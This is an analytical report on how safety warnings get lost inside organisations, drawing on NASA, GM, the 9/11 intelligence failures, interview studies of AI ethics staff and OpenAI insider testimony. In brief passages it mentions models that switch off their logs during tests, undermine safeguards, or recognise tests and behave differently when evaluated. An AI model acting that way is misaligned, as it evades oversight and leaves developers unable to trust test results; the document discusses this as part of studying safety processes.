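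In 2005, an outside task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again. The three it had not fully met were stopping the loss of foam, toughening the shuttle, and being able to repair it in orbit. Seven members added a separate statement criticizing NASA's leadership and rigor. On the first flight after the accident, the fuel tank again shed a large piece of foam. It missed the shuttle, but NASA suspended flights for almost a year.

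NASA lost no more shuttles before the fleet retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. It had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68% chance of losing none in the remaining 22.

### The ignition switch

In some GM cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, a heavy key ring or a jolt could turn the ignition switch out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM took more than a decade to recall 2.6 million of these cars. The company had counted at least 13 deaths when The Vindicator published *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

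GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall took so long. His findings show that different groups knew different parts of the answer. Engineers knew that the switch turned too easily and that cars were stalling, but they considered stalling an inconvenience because they did not realize that it disabled the airbags. GM's lawyers knew about crashes in which airbags had failed, and Insurance Journal (2014) reported that they did not act on warnings that the company could face punitive damages. A product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints in a company parking lot.

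*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a GM review committee that brought together engineers from different vehicle systems to recognize when a problem in one system affected another. The committee did not connect the ignition switch problem to the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper made that connection in a 2007 crash report, and GM had a copy. GM's shared records also did not show that an engineer had approved a stronger switch in 2006. The engineer had not changed the part number, so investigators who compared older and newer cars could not see why the newer ones were safer.

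There is little sign that groups at GM were protecting themselves from each other. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that Valukas had found no conspiracy and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Information did stop between groups, but mostly because of the division of labor. Staff used the name "GM salute" for crossing their arms and pointing at others to show that a problem was someone else's responsibility.

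Valukas's independence is open to doubt because his law firm was GM's outside counsel. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report amounted to a corporate defense against criminal charges. It objected that he had interviewed over 230 people without asking anyone about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. In 2015, GM admitted that it had concealed the defect from its regulator and agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges. The admission undermines innocent confusion as an explanation for roughly the last two years before the recall. But it concerns what GM told outsiders and does not show that one team hid the defect from another.

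GM dismissed 15 employees, appointed a new head of vehicle safety and set up a program encouraging staff to report hazards. It then announced a record number of recalls, which one U.S. senator called a good sign. The increase may well mean that staff were reporting more problems, but it could also mean that GM was searching through old complaints while under scrutiny from Congress.

### The hijackers the FBI was not looking for

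In January 2000, the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar to a gathering of suspected al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. In March, it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about their travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). The government did not put either man on its watchlist until August 2001.

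An FBI officer on assignment at the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. The message was never sent, and the Inspector General thought this was probably because of its format or because it needed editing. According to a note in the CIA's computer system, a deputy chief of the unit tracking Osama bin Laden gave instructions to hold it "for now". Everyone involved who was interviewed later said they did not remember the message. On the same day, another CIA officer cabled colleagues that the FBI already had Mihdhar's travel documents, but investigators never confirmed this.

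The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president created to investigate the attacks, described a later failure in more detail. On June 11, 2001, analysts from both agencies met FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole. The analysts showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why the photographs had been taken and what other information there was. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him directly and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information. An FBI analyst assumed that the CIA analyst would have spoken up if he had known the answers. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting.

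Rules known as "the wall", which limited what intelligence staff could share with criminal investigators, then slowed the search. In August, an FBI analyst told one of the Cole agents that he could not join the search for Mihdhar and had to destroy his copy of the request. The commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules, because the agents could have searched under their existing criminal case. The FBI instead assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed 30 days to begin it. Staff who are unsure of a rule's limits and expect trouble for breaking it can therefore withhold information that the rule allows them to share.

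There is evidence of rivalry between the CIA and the FBI. Some CIA employees called one of the FBI officers working among them a "mole" for the bureau's New York office, and one said the CIA was not going to "spoon feed" the FBI. A CIA officer who briefed the FBI about Mihdhar wrote down exactly what he had said, in case the bureau later complained that he had left something out, and his account did not mention the visa.

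Information also failed to travel within each agency. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The managers to whom he addressed the memo did not see it before the attacks. The FBI's computer system did not notify people when a document was addressed to them, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004). Inside the CIA's counterterrorism center, separate units failed to combine what they knew about Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. In January 2001, a CIA officer failed to pass on an important identification to an FBI colleague who was also his friend. The commission cited this as an example of gaps arising despite "mutual goodwill".

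The case clearly meets the requirement that information existed but did not pass between groups. The agencies also had somewhat opposed interests, since each wanted to control its own sources and investigations. But workload, unclear duties and misunderstood rules explain most of the individual failures at least as well as rivalry does. The unsent message is the failure most likely to have been caused by rivalry, but the surviving evidence cannot settle whether it was. CIA officers named in the Inspector General's inquiry complained in a joint response that the inquiry had used the records selectively, which is another reason to be cautious about any single document.

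### What happened after agencies had to share

The commission's *How to Do It* chapter argued that agency staff risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing information but no punishment for keeping it to themselves. It recommended replacing "need to know" with "need to share", making databases searchable across agencies, and putting joint planning under a new counterterrorism center. The Justice Department's Inspector General proposed smaller changes, such as giving written responsibilities to officers assigned to another agency and setting rules for when to record an informal briefing.

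In 2004, Congress created a director of national intelligence, wrote the new center into law and required a system for sharing terrorism information, according to a summary by the Center for Public Integrity. Progress was slow. Government auditors kept the sharing of terrorism information on their list of high-risk problems from 2005 to 2017.

Two cases from 2009 show that sharing information is not always enough. FBI staff in San Diego saw messages from an army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, to the radical cleric Anwar al-Aulaqi and passed their concern to a team in Washington. That team looked into Hasan about five months later and decided not to interview him. In November, he killed 13 people at Fort Hood. The next month, a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. Agencies had already exchanged much of the relevant information, and a White House review concluded that the main failure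 was in putting it together. Wider access also made it possible for an army intelligence analyst to leak about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a shared network in 2010, and the State Department then cut off some of that access.

### Hindsight and missing successes

One objection is that every warning looks clear after a disaster. The 9/11 Commission raised this objection to its own work, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote that relevant signals are much easier to pick out afterwards. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings about al-Qaeda, and probably hundreds of thousands.

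Some people recognized the danger at the time and left a dated record, which is the best reply to the objection about hindsight. Thiokol's engineers objected before the launch. The FBI agent excluded from the search for Mihdhar wrote in August 2001 that "someday someone will die". These warnings were not products of hindsight, although hindsight may exaggerate how much they stood out from others. The reply is weaker for GM, where many of the engineers who knew about the stalling did not see it as dangerous.

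The complaint that inquiries study only failures is harder to answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of projects end in disaster and that investigators find a stalled warning in 90% of those. If 85% of successful projects also had a stalled warning, finding one would raise the estimated chance of disaster only from 1% to about 1.06%. If 30% of successful projects had one, the chance would rise to about 2.9%. Inquiries rarely measure how many successful projects had stalled warnings. Confidential reporting of near misses, as in aviation, is one way to start collecting that data.

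Some of the investigators did look beyond the failure itself. Vaughan traced decisions about the O-rings through years of successful flights. The Columbia board compared NASA with nuclear submarine operations and other dangerous but apparently reliable operations. The 9/11 Commission found that the same agencies had shared information widely in the last weeks of 1999 and early January 2000, when public fear of attacks around the millennium was high, so they could evidently overcome their rivalry. But the message about Mihdhar's visa stalled in that same period, so more sharing overall does not guarantee that any particular warning gets through.

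### How AI labs differ

AI labs move much faster than these organizations did. Damage to the O-rings first appeared more than four years before the Challenger accident, and GM's delay lasted over a decade. A lab may have only weeks between a test result and a launch, so short delays can do more harm, and the FBI's 30-day deadline for a "routine" request would be far too slow. Escalation failed at OpenAI in 2026 despite the company's speed. Frequent launches also give staff more chances to get used to an anomaly, because every release without a visible accident can become a reason to accept the same behavior in the next model.

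Labs are also smaller than GM was. GM had more than 200,000 employees, while a leading lab has thousands, so a tester's note passes through fewer layers to reach the chief executive. But the Kuala Lumpur cables show that even a small number of readers can still fail to act if each thinks someone else has.

Many engineers at NASA and GM stayed for decades. AI researchers can often leave for a competitor or start their own company, so they should be less afraid to deliver bad news. But when they leave, the lab loses their knowledge of which old problems remain unfixed. The FBI had a similar problem with supervisors in its counterterrorism program, who often moved on within two years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the supervisors' analysts often knew more about the work than the supervisors did.

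The largest difference between these cases and AI labs may be that lab staff disagree about what counts as danger. Everyone at NASA understood that a failed seal could kill the crew, and they argued about how likely it was. Staff at an AI lab may disagree about whether a model that switches off its log in a test is dangerous at all. GM is the closest parallel, because its engineers called a stall an inconvenience and so did not treat it as urgently as a safety defect. OpenAI's decision to treat undermining safeguards as a "research category" can likewise keep a finding out of a launch review. Such a label may reflect honest uncertainty, but a team that wants to launch can also use it to argue that a finding is less urgent, without hiding anything.

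## Interview studies of ethics and safety staff in technology companies

Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed people who work on AI ethics, or "responsible AI", in technology companies. These interviews take place during ordinary work, whereas official inquiries usually start after a disaster. The staff look for harms such as discrimination, toxic output and loss of privacy. Like a safety team in an AI lab, they test other people's products and try to persuade those people to act on the results.

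### Getting access to the product

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023. The participants worked on AI ethics in the United States, or had done so in the previous three years. Their eight companies ran social media platforms or sold technology to businesses. The participants' teams sat inside product or engineering divisions but owned no product. One participant's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but still had to find products to work on.

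At companies without a formal process, product teams had no duty to tell the ethics team what they were building. Ethics staff found out through friendly contacts, workshops and talks, which took time away from testing. The product teams that gave them access were often those where somebody cared about ethics and had time to spare.

Other companies required an ethics review before release, alongside privacy and security reviews. One participant said the review was optional at first, with staff "banging on virtual doors", and became compulsory with support from leaders. Product teams then had to submit documents, and reviewers could require essential changes before a release. But a compulsory review did not guarantee influence. At a company with well-defined release procedures, an applied scientist who joined work on a major launch learned that there were three months left and that "it doesn't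 matter what you find".

A team with the right to review a product can still depend on the product team for the information and access it needs for testing. Participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had trouble getting both. One product manager said that teams sometimes kept release dates secret. Another participant could not get an interface that matched the released product and had to write scripts to collect its output. Documentation was often so poor that ethics staff could not understand a system without help from the people who ran it.

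A product team that hides nothing can therefore still prevent a finding by being slow to help the ethics team. If the ethics team tests an older version instead, the product team can fairly object that the result may not apply to the new one.

Some product teams do not know that their company has an ethics team they could inform. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts, but division of labor explains this result better than rivalry does, because a manager cannot deliberately withhold information from a team they have never heard of.

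The study consisted mainly of 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff, and about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. One director outside the ethics field said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. However, academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

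### Turning a harm into a number

Ethics staff have to explain their findings to people whom the company judges by other measures. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, reported on 26 interviews from late 2019 with staff at 19 organizations. More than half worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Interviewees in product teams often had to express their results as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even when these measures did not fit.

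A finding can lose much of its meaning as it passes from ethics staff to a product team. Suppose ethics staff discover a serious harm to a small group of users and, to interest the product team, estimate what it will cost the company. The estimate is low because few users are affected, so the product team puts the problem off. The severity of the harm has dropped out of the discussion, even though nobody concealed it. Ahlawat and colleagues' participants found it hard to justify work on problems that affected few people. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get an unfair result fixed if the fix would badly hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future.

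The demand for numbers can also shift the burden of proof. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and the company kept prioritizing changes that increased use of the platform. Engineers who tried tools for measuring fairness asked ethics staff whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer. The question is reasonable for someone who has to decide whether a product is ready, and a tester who reports six bad trials in 200 should likewise expect to be asked what failure rate is acceptable.

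Staff can sometimes get a warning heard by describing it in terms of product quality or legal risk. One of Ali and colleagues' participants rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Citing legal risk worked even better. A participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Findings that affect neither sales nor legal risk are the most likely to be ignored.

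### Staying welcome

Ethics staff who rely on goodwill have to consider how each request might affect the next one. A participant in Ali and colleagues' study said she was supposed to contact engineers, "but you can't ping them too much". Some of her counterparts focused on product teams that cared about the work and gave up on those that were indifferent or annoyed.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had taken on responsibility for ethics at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, and also drew on long-term observation of the industry. A senior research leader told them that an ethics process must not be a "massive roadblock that adds no value", because people would ignore it if they were free to.

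Ahlawat and colleagues found that some staff narrowed their requests in advance to what they thought a product team would accept. Outsiders can easily miss this. Suppose an ethics team finds ten problems, expects the product team to fix three, and raises only those three. If the product team fixes them, the company's records will show perfect cooperation. The other seven problems may appear only in the ethics team's notes.

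In these interviews, the team that found the flaw holds it back to protect its access to the product, whereas in economic models of disclosure the team with something to lose hides it. Information doesn't pass between the groups because one wants a quick launch and the other wants repairs. Understaffing could also explain why findings go unreported. A small team with many products to check has to choose its priorities, and several participants described dropping lesser problems for lack of staff. To tell rivalry from understaffing, an investigator would need to know whether the team held back its most serious findings or its least serious ones.

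Personal risk is another reason for staff to stay silent. One of Ali and colleagues' participants had started the ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch. He thought he would then have to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protection if he did. Others said that promotion depended on launches and business targets, and that people from marginalized backgrounds faced the greatest pressure. These accounts are better evidence of fear than of rivalry, although people may also fear that a rival team will complain to a manager.

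### When contacts move

Warnings passed through personal contacts can get lost when those contacts change jobs. Rakova and colleagues found that information about responsible AI spread mainly through individual relationships. Ali and colleagues' participants described frequent reorganizations, which companies use to move people quickly between projects. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried.

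A reorganization can undo the months an ethics researcher has spent getting to know an engineer who can explain a system and will take a concern seriously. When the engineer is moved to another product, the researcher has to start again with a replacement, who may not know about earlier warnings or informal promises to fix a problem later. Written records would help, but some of the companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left.

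This can happen without rivalry. A reorganization can also create useful contacts, as OpenAI's leaders hoped when they moved safety teams into research in 2026.

### Why a product team might be right

Nearly all these accounts come from the people who gave the warnings, and product teams may have good reasons to discount some of the warnings. Engineers often know best whether a harm is technically possible. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies sometimes leave that judgment to them, which also lets them dismiss the harm as unrealistic. The people who know the most may also gain the most from a launch, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether their objection to a warning reflects expertise or self-interest.

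Many participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study saw their role as providing information and did not think they had the background to decide on product trade-offs. One was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make those decisions, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

Working close to product teams also has advantages. In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, participants pointed out that internal reviewers have more access to information, though outsiders can apply pressure more freely. Ethics staff inside engineering groups can learn about a product while there is still time to change it, and several participants in Ali and colleagues' study had their best experiences when they joined a project early.

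Many of the complaints from ethics staff concerned decisions rather than failures to pass on information. In one case, an ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product. The product team refused because it considered the feature exciting and easy to sell, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. Participants also told Ahlawat and colleagues that people inside the company had already known about some problems that made news after a release, but the company had not prioritized fixing them. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organization did not carry out.

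It is often hard to tell whether a product team rejected a finding or never properly considered it. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants could describe their tests in detail but knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions.

### From ethics teams to frontier labs

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Studies from 2023 onwards described more jobs dedicated to responsible AI, more standard documents and more internal databases of reported failures than earlier studies did. Some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

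That figure shows how often researchers heard the complaint, not how many companies or findings it applied to. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the papers. Only two reported controlled experiments. Most of the studies were about older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues called for research inside frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

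Some newer studies come closer to AI labs. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 red teamers, who test generative AI by trying to make it misbehave. They included staff at technology companies who looked for racial and religious bias, which is closer to traditional ethics work than to testing whether a model deceives its developers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with a group that included at least four former research scientists from frontier AI companies. The interviews covered deployment decisions but focused on the automation of AI research, so the study provides little evidence on whether warnings reach the people who need them.

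Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees of frontier companies may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers for similar reasons. It adds that people can become more dishonest as a group when they share a reward, such as a launch or a rise in the company's value. Academic interviewers face the same problems. Refusals could make the results look better or worse than the reality, since frightened employees may stay silent about serious failures and satisfied ones may see no reason to take part.

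Even frank interviews would not show how often findings get lost. Suppose two companies each have a ten-person ethics team that produces 100 findings a year, and one company loses five of them while the other loses 50. Everyone on both teams might know of a lost finding and describe it truthfully, so the interviews could sound much the same. Interviews also cannot establish that the warnings were correct. Successful warnings are especially hard to study because, as Metcalf and colleagues noted, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

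It is also uncertain how closely the ethics staff of 2020 resemble the alignment researchers of 2026, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify 3,536 research papers from the two fields. The model classified 95.4% of them as not substantively engaging with the other field. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and existing harms, while safety papers tried to anticipate risks from new capabilities. Harms that have not happened yet are even harder to express in lost customers. The study covered only research papers, so it does not show how employers treat the researchers.

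How much a team depends on its colleagues probably matters more than whether it works on ethics or safety. An alignment researcher who helps train a model can test it without asking a product team for access, and senior leaders may be required to consider the result before release. A safety team that has to ask another group for the final version of a model, or for the compute to test it, has the same reason to avoid offending colleagues that the ethics staff had.

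## Testimony and insider accounts from OpenAI

OpenAI has the fullest public record of any AI lab, mainly because one of its founders took it to court. Elon Musk helped set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, left in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich themselves. At the trial, held in federal court in Oakland, California, from April to May 2026, several former executives, directors and safety staff testified. Other insiders have spoken outside court since 2024. Unlike the ethics staff in the interview studies, many of these people named the model or the colleague they were talking about, which makes it easier to see where each warning failed.

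### A disputed exemption

An internal panel called the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review OpenAI's models before release. Mira Murati, chief technology officer until 2024, said in a video deposition that Altman told her the legal department had decided one new GPT model did not need this review. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that when a lawyer asked Murati whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

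This was a near miss, which disaster inquiries rarely record. It ended well because Murati had a second source and was senior enough to use it. A tester several levels down would have found it much harder to question the chief executive's word or call the company's top lawyer.

Murati's testimony does not establish the cause, however. She learned the legal position from Kwon, and Altman may have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. She described "misalignment" between the two men's versions.

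Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model Murati described, her testimony contradicts the first assumption, because she said the review went ahead.

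### GPT-4 in India

In another case, Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the incident to the jury, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

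Campbell said the model did not present a huge risk, but she objected because the company needed to "set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful. Her reasoning resembles Diane Vaughan's account of NASA, since skipping one review without an accident can make the next review easier to skip.

The India release showed that the board's review protected users only if everyone able to release the model waited for it, including a partner with its own product to launch. The case does not fit the definition of internal competition, because Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies. No one hid a finding either, since the reviewers had not yet done the work that might have produced one.

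OpenAI's directors may also have learned of such a breach late. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarizes an extract in The Atlantic from the book *Empire of AI*. The extract drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees and described directors discovering that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's protocols. That breach may well have been the India release.

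Campbell also testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there. In 2024 the company dissolved her team and the Superalignment team. OpenAI let members of both teams look for other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none where she could continue the work and left. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

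### What the directors knew

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the board had come to doubt what he told it. She listed complaints from senior leaders, resistance to oversight and lies, and said that others had begun "copying" his dishonesty. Helen Toner, another former director, described a pattern of behavior with "no one single cause", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

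Shivon Zilis, also a former director, made the most specific complaint. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" because the company had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). A board that does not know about a launch cannot ask for the test results behind it. Still, none of these witnesses described management keeping a dangerous finding about ChatGPT from the directors, and nobody has shown that it did.

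Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati agreed in her testimony that Altman pitted executives against each other, and said he would tell one person something and another the opposite.

This could obstruct safety information even if no team had anything to hide. Like the mistrustful students in the French experiments, executives who distrust each other are less likely to share what they have heard, so a false or mistaken statement goes uncorrected for longer. Murati discovered the discrepancy about the exemption by comparing accounts with Kwon. It is harder to know how often other executives did not compare accounts.

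### The company's answer and the verdict

Altman told the jury that he considered himself honest and trustworthy. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" with the board and said he regretted the misunderstandings, but denied trying to deceive it, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those answers are about his honesty in general and do not explain the conversation Murati described.

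The company's main witness on safety was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024. He said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety, and that about 200 of its employees worked on safety. Kolter had a close view of the company's procedures, but he arrived after the dispute over the exemption and after Altman's dismissal, so he could not contradict Murati's and McCauley's accounts of them. The number of safety staff is also weak evidence of whether anyone listens to them.

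Another witness for the company, Joshua Achiam, was its chief futurist when he testified. He recalled an all-staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk, then OpenAI's leader, explained why he was leaving. Achiam thought Musk was proposing to race towards AGI, which seemed unsafe to him, and said so in front of everyone. Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy, inscribed with a message to keep being "a jackass for safety". The trophy came from Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Support from peers can make it easier to speak up, even after a powerful person has responded badly.

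On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The legal deadlines were two to three years, and OpenAI had argued that he knew about the plans for a for-profit company long before he sued. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

The jurors decided whether Musk had met the deadline. They did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Murati, whether the India release broke a rule, or whether the directors had received the information they needed, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the testimony.

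### Leike and the promised compute

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Altman publicly agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

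Fortune's sources said the team had never received the 20% of compute that OpenAI had promised it. Part of the dispute may come from the wording of the pledge. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5% of the 2023 supply each year. If OpenAI's total supply then doubled every year, a hypothetical rate, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. Researchers who heard "20%" could reasonably have expected a much larger share.

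This ambiguity does not excuse the company, since Fortune's sources described a shortfall that began in the first year. The allocation records would show how large it was. Whatever its size, this is the clearest case at OpenAI of a safety group losing a contest for resources. Some research was probably never done as a result, so any warnings it would have produced never existed.

Leike's complaint about priorities differs from his complaint about compute because he had argued about priorities with the company's leaders, who understood his position and disagreed with it. Altman later gave a similar explanation for why many safety researchers had left, telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of the traditional work on AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Delivering a warning more efficiently will not help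 much if leaders reject the reasoning behind it.

### Shorter tests and "siloed" procedures

OpenAI's May 2024 launch of GPT-4o is the best-known case of a rushed safety test. Anonymous employees told The Washington Post that the safety team had one week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

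Both statements could be true, because a team can complete every test on its list in a week and still learn too little about rare behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in one trial out of 200 on average, and the team has time for 200 trials. The team has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With eight weeks and 1,600 trials, the chance of missing the behavior falls to about 0.03%. The team could honestly report no failures after the shorter test, so readers would need to know how many trials it had run.

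Similar complaints returned in 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and questioned whether descriptions of reduced testing were fair. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report, explaining that it was not a frontier model, the industry's term for the most advanced systems.

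A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" even for staff, adding, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The person also couldn't find out whether OpenAI had kept a promise or who was working on it. A product engineer in this position might not know whom to tell about a strange test result. A safety promise can also lapse without anyone deciding to break it, if the people who made it have moved on and their successors have never heard of it.

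People at OpenAI often moved between teams. In July 2024 the company reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team responsible for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team because he wanted to write code again. A former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had consolidated its safety governance under one committee and spread the preparedness work across several teams. The single committee might make it clearer who decides, but dividing the work means that findings have to pass between more teams.

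The former employee did not blame rivalry, and the description does not imply it. Division of labor and secrecy each explain the problem at least as well. The account is also anonymous and covers one person's experience in an unnamed part of the company.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's launch safety reports, was unusually well placed to see what happened between testing and publication. In his essay for The Atlantic, he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that relying on failures to learn guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable, as quoted in Bot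 Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

He complained mostly about the company's lack of know-how. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had not met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or nuclear reactors from melting down, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational but detailed Chinese account of the essay. He also doubted that a model that did well in safety tests would behave well in use, because models can sometimes recognize a test. Staff rushing to the next launch seldom had a chance to consider major changes.

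Robinson called his colleagues smart and hardworking people who "try to make good choices", in a passage quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He was better placed than most insiders to notice if one team was hiding findings from another or watering them down, but none of the criticisms reported from his essay is about this. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

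Others in the field disagreed about Robinson's argument. Achiam, who had left OpenAI by then, agreed with him that safety practices that had been adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works at OpenAI, said that aviation had learned its lessons slowly and painfully, and that AI has less time. The online commentator roon told another former employee that iterative deployment had been a great success.

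*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. According to the article, many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt they had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

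The executives had heard at least the general warning. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. "Out of touch" might mean that particular findings were not reaching leaders, or that leaders had seen them and were less worried. The anonymous quotations don't show which is the case, and the two would need different remedies.

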